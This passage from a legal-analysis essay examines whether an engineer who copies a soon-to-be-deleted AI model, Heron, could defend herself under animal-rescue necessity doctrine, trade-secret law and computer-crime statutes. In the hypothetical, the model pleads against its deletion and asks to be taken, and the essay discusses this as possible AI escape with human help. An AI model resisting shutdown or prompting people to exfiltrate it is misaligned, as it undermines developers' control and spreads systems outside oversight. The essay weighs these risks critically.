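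Sealing the copy answers part of the objection, and Pruitt could go further by surrendering it. California's hot-car law requires rescuers to hand the animal to the first official who responds, and its rule for escaped prisoners requires them to report to the authorities as soon as they are safe. Once surrendered, the drive would be evidence, and the state would probably have to keep it until the trial and any appeal were over, so prosecuting Pruitt could preserve Heron for years. After that, the police would ordinarily return the stolen material to its owner, who would delete it.

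### Her belief and her own part in the emergency

Few jurors would doubt Pruitt's sincerity, since she has given up her career and left a written record of every request. The legal opinion she obtained is easier to attack. Any lawyer advising her after April 30, 2026, had to address the ruling against Hsiung, and a careful one might have refused to write an opinion. Under California's aiding and abetting law, people who advise and encourage a crime are guilty of it if they know of the plan and intend to help it succeed. A lawyer who honestly answers a legal question does not aid a crime in this sense, but one who wrote mainly to give Pruitt something to show on camera would be taking a risk.

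It is harder to judge whether the belief was reasonable. Long, Sebo and their colleagues do not say that any particular model has interests, and Pruitt thinks only that Heron may be conscious. If she puts the chance at 15 percent, she must also accept an 85 percent chance that deleting Heron would not cause the harm she fears.

People sometimes act reasonably on odds like that, as when a neighbor who smells gas breaks down a door even though the cause is usually harmless. But a fire inspector can determine afterwards whether there was a leak, and people know from experience how often that smell means danger. Nobody has comparable experience with models, so a jury could not tell whether 15 percent was a sensible estimate or a guess.

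The last of the six requirements, that the defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency, has rarely been a problem for open rescuers, who don't work for the farms they enter. It could be a problem for Pruitt because she works for the company. If she helped write the deletion plan, she resembles the dog-sitter who locks the dog in the car. If she helped train Heron to talk about its own feelings, a prosecutor could argue that she had produced the pleas that moved her. An engineer who had worked on an unrelated product would have little trouble meeting this requirement.

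### What prosecutors could charge

Ordinary theft law fits copying poorly, because a thief must intend to deprive the owner of something and the company still has Heron. Trade-secret law does not require anything to go missing. According to *People v. Farell* (2002), a case note by the law firm Proskauer, an engineer at Digital Equipment Corporation printed out confidential chip designs on his last day at work. He was convicted under section 499c of the California Penal Code, which covers trade-secret theft, although printing a file leaves the original in place.

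Pruitt could face four main charges. The last column of this table is inference.

| Charge | State of mind required | Would mistaken legal advice help? |
|---|---|---|
| California trade-secret theft (section 499c) | Intent to withhold control of the secret from its owner, or to appropriate it for her own or another's use | Possibly |
| California copying of computer data without permission (section 502) | Knowledge of what she was doing | Probably not |
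| Federal trade-secret theft (section 1832) | Intent that someone other than the owner benefit economically, and intent or knowledge that the owner would be injured | Less than proof that she wanted nobody to profit |
| Federal computer fraud | Intentional access to something off limits to her | Probably not |

The first charge gives her the best chance of showing a jury the lawyer's opinion. Under section 499c, as published on FindLaw, the prosecution must prove one of the two purposes in the table. She would say that she did not want to use Heron or take it from anyone. The prosecutor would reply that a company that cannot delete its own model has lost control of it, which seems right.

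Strictly speaking, Pruitt could believe that necessity justified the copy and still intend to withhold control. But the appeal judges overturned Hsiung's conviction for interfering with a business on similar facts, and Pruitt could ask for the same generous reading. The judges also cited *People v. Stewart* (1976), which held that a man accused of embezzlement was entitled to a jury instruction on his honest belief that he had authority to take the money. Pruitt has a weaker case than he did, because she knew the company had said no.

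A mistake about the facts can also defeat specific intent. The California Supreme Court held in *People v. Hendrix* (2022), a burglary case, that such a mistake "need not be reasonable, just genuinely held." If Pruitt had misread an email and thought a director had approved the copy, she could have a defense, however careless she had been. Being wrong about whether Heron is conscious would not help her in the same way, because she meant to take the copy either way.

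Section 502 is much more dangerous for her, as the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Hawkins* (2002) illustrates. David Hawkins, a support engineer at a small network-security company, had access to its source code through his job. He left and developed a competing product, and investigators later found versions of the code on a computer in his apartment. The jury acquitted him of trade-secret theft but convicted him of knowingly accessing and copying data without permission. He received three years' probation, with six months in jail as a condition. On appeal, the judges held that "knowingly" means awareness of the facts and does not require specific intent. Accidental copying would have been a defense.

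Pruitt copied Heron deliberately and says so on camera. Her lawyer's opinion would probably be irrelevant to this charge, as Hsiung's was to the charge of refusing to leave. Prosecutors would find section 502 easier to use because nobody has to tell the defendant to stop first, and they can charge it as a felony. The statute exempts employees who act within the scope of their jobs. This could protect an engineer who archives models for the company, but is unlikely to protect one who takes a model home after the company has refused. The judges in *Hawkins* explained that another exemption covers trivial misuse, such as playing a game at work, if it either does not injure the employer or uses no more than $100 worth of supplies or services. That exemption covers copying only when it is incidental to such misuse, and copying Heron was Pruitt's whole purpose.

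### Federal charges and the company's own lawsuit

Federal trade-secret law covers copying. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.15 Theft of Trade Secrets (18 U.S.C. § 1832)*, lists copying, duplicating, downloading and transmitting alongside stealing. But prosecutors must also prove that the defendant intended an economic benefit for someone other than the owner. According to *1133. 18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four*, an archived page from the U.S. Department of Justice's manual, prosecutors cannot use the statute against a person who does not intend anyone to gain economically.

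This may be Pruitt's strongest defense to any of the charges, but it depends on what she does with the copy. Nobody profits if she keeps it on a sealed drive. If she gave Heron to a group that charged people to talk to it, or released it for businesses to use, a prosecutor could argue that she meant them to profit. The requirement of injury would not protect her. The U.S. Department of Justice's *1134. 18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Five*, also archived, explains that prosecutors do not have to prove malice. It is enough that she was practically certain of causing the owner some disadvantage, and losing exclusive control of a model is a disadvantage.

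If prosecutors charged Pruitt and a colleague with conspiracy, they would not have to prove that Heron was a trade secret, only that the two reasonably believed it was and agreed to convert it for someone's economic benefit. Sending the copy abroad could lead to a much more serious charge, economic espionage, which covers thefts meant to benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, even if the benefit is not economic. A state-run institute that offered to host Heron might therefore expose both itself and Pruitt to this charge. Under the U.S. Code (2017), a court can fine an organization convicted of economic espionage $10 million or three times the value of the secret to it, whichever is greater.

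Whether Pruitt violated the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act could depend on what access her job gave her. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a six-justice majority rejected the government's broad reading of the law, as Mann reported on SCOTUSblog. Employees exceed their authorized access when they reach files, folders or databases that are "off limits" to them, according to the ruling as quoted by the law firm Steptoe, but not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The Congressional Research Service explains that the government's reading would have let private agreements and terms of service define the limits of the crime. Her lawyer's opinion would not have given Pruitt access she lacked, but if her work already gave her access to Heron's files, this charge should fail even without the opinion.

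The company need not wait for a prosecutor. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* notes that victims may sue for double damages, attorneys' fees and equitable relief, meaning a court order to do or stop doing something. Within days of the video, the company could ask a judge to order Pruitt to return or destroy the copy. She might then have to choose between giving up Heron and going to jail for contempt, long before any jury heard her reasons.

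### What a discarded model is worth

The Utah jury acquitted after doubting that two sick piglets were worth anything to Smithfield. A competitor might pay billions of dollars for a leading AI model, but Heron is not one, and its owner is about to destroy it. Pruitt's lawyer could argue that the company must think the model is worth less than nothing, since it will not let someone else pay for the disk.

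This argument is flawed because a trade secret's value lies in other people not having it. Section 499c requires that the information have independent economic value because it is not generally known. A company may have no use for an old model and still lose a great deal if a rival studies how it was made. The company's refusal of Pruitt's offer is consistent with this, because deleting the model is one way to keep the secret.

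Prosecutors have to prove this kind of value, and they sometimes fail. Proskauer's *People v. Laiwala* (2004) describes an engineer accused of copying a DVD protection system as he left his job. An appeals court reversed his conviction because too little evidence showed that the "master key" he had taken drew economic value from being secret. If free models had overtaken Heron and the company had published its methods, the state could have the same trouble. Jurors can also be skeptical of large figures. Cisco had bought Hawkins's employer for about $31 million, but his jury did not find that the source code was worth more than $2.5 million.

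None of this would defeat the section 502 charge, which does not require the data to be valuable. Hawkins's conviction on that charge stood even though the jury had cleared him of taking a trade secret.

### Necessity in a federal courtroom

The animal cases went to trial in state courts. Pruitt would have more reason to fear a federal prosecution, because the Supreme Court has questioned whether the necessity defense exists in federal law at all.

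*United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001) concerned a group that supplied marijuana to patients with a doctor's approval. California law allowed this, but federal law did not. A federal judge ordered the group to stop, but it carried on openly and pleaded medical necessity when the government began contempt proceedings. The judge rejected the plea for lack of evidence that each recipient was in actual danger of imminent harm. The Ninth Circuit was more sympathetic, but the Supreme Court reversed its decision.

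Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for five justices, called it an open question whether federal courts may ever recognize a necessity defense not provided by statute. He left it unanswered because, in his view, the defense cannot succeed where the legislature has already made a "determination of values." Congress had done so by classing marijuana as a drug with no accepted medical use. Justice John Paul Stevens and two others agreed with the result but objected that the opinion went further than the case required.

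A prosecutor could use both parts of the opinion against Pruitt. No federal statute gives her a necessity defense, and Congress has decided when people may disclose trade secrets without permission. She could answer that Congress considered medical marijuana and rejected it, but has never considered whether an AI model might have interests of its own. That distinction is fair, but it would not remove the doubt about whether a judge may create the defense. The Ninth Circuit does still publish a model jury instruction on necessity, which its trial judges can give.

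If the judge did consider the defense, Pruitt would have one advantage over many protesters. Under *Schoon*, the tax office case, necessity requires a direct link between the illegal act and the harm it prevents. Making a copy preserves Heron's weights without anyone having to change a policy. The defense could still fail if the harm was not imminent or was not one the law recognizes.

If a federal judge in the company's lawsuit ordered Pruitt to destroy the copy and she refused, her position would be even closer to the cooperative's. The justices held that a judge deciding whether to issue such an order may not ignore a choice Congress made in a statute, even to prevent suffering.

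### What the jurors would see

Pruitt's jurors would see a hard drive, whereas the jurors in St. George saw a piglet's bloodied face. No veterinarian could examine Heron, and researchers have no test for a model's suffering that both sides would accept. Pruitt could, however, offer text in which the model objects to its deletion and asks to be taken, a kind of evidence that animals cannot provide.

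On a charge where her beliefs matter, Pruitt could probably get the replies admitted to show why she acted, as the defendants in *Marsh* should have been allowed to do with their scientific reports. Using the replies as proof of what Heron wants is more awkward. In *People v. Goldsmith* (2014), a case about red-light cameras, the California Supreme Court reasoned that the hearsay rule covers statements by people, not machines. The rule would therefore not bar the replies if Heron is like a camera, but Pruitt's whole case depends on Heron being different from one.

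The prosecutor could put different questions to the same model. If Heron produces a plea for its life when Pruitt asks whether it is afraid, but a cheerful farewell when someone asks whether it is ready to retire, jurors would have good reason to distrust both answers. Answers that stayed the same under hostile questioning would be better evidence than the transcript Lemoine published. They would still not establish that the model felt anything, since training could make them consistent without making the model conscious.

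Heron's request to be taken could also frighten the jury. If its replies persuaded an engineer to carry a copy out of the company, the prosecutor could describe the case as an AI system escaping with human help. Pruitt would look less like a rescuer and more like someone the AI had used, an accusation nobody could make against a person who rescued a piglet. She could reduce the damage by showing, if it was true, that she had reached her view before she read the replies.

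### Whether the template transfers

The first argument for trying it is that the activists in Utah and Merced won without a necessity defense. Their openness brought publicity, and the trials gave sympathetic defendants a chance to explain themselves. Pruitt could be more sympathetic than most of them. She acted alone, cut no fence, brought no disease into a barn and did not interrupt a day of the company's work. The company might not want its staff to testify about Heron's replies, and it could ask prosecutors to drop the case, as Ridglan did in 2024. If prosecutors went ahead and she lost, she could ask an appeal court to decide whether "someone else" can include an AI, a question that a petition to the company could never bring before a court.

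That last hope is the weakest part of the plan. Hsiung's judges needed only one missing requirement to reject his defense, and they left the question about animals open. Judges in Pruitt's case could rely on any of several missing requirements and never mention machine consciousness. Prosecutors could also charge her under section 502 alone, in which case she would lose the argument about value and her lawyer's opinion would be of little use. The plan would still offer publicity and the chance of a sympathetic jury.

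Filming a rescue does not endanger the rescued hen, but thieves and foreign intelligence services can learn from Pruitt's video that a private citizen is holding a copy of Heron. Imitators would add to the danger, because each would leave another model outside its developer's control and not all of them would seal the drive, whereas people who imitate the Merced defendants take more chickens to sanctuaries. An employee caught after planning to sell a model could also claim to have acted for its welfare, and a jury would struggle to distinguish that employee from someone like Pruitt.

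The strongest argument against using the template is therefore that the public would have to rely on the judgment of whoever happens to have access. An open rescuer who is wrong about a hen has taken a few dollars' worth of property, but an engineer who is wrong about a model may have released a dangerous system that could not suffer. Companies would probably respond by giving fewer employees access to old models. They might also stop interviewing models before retirement, for fear of prompting another plea for rescue.
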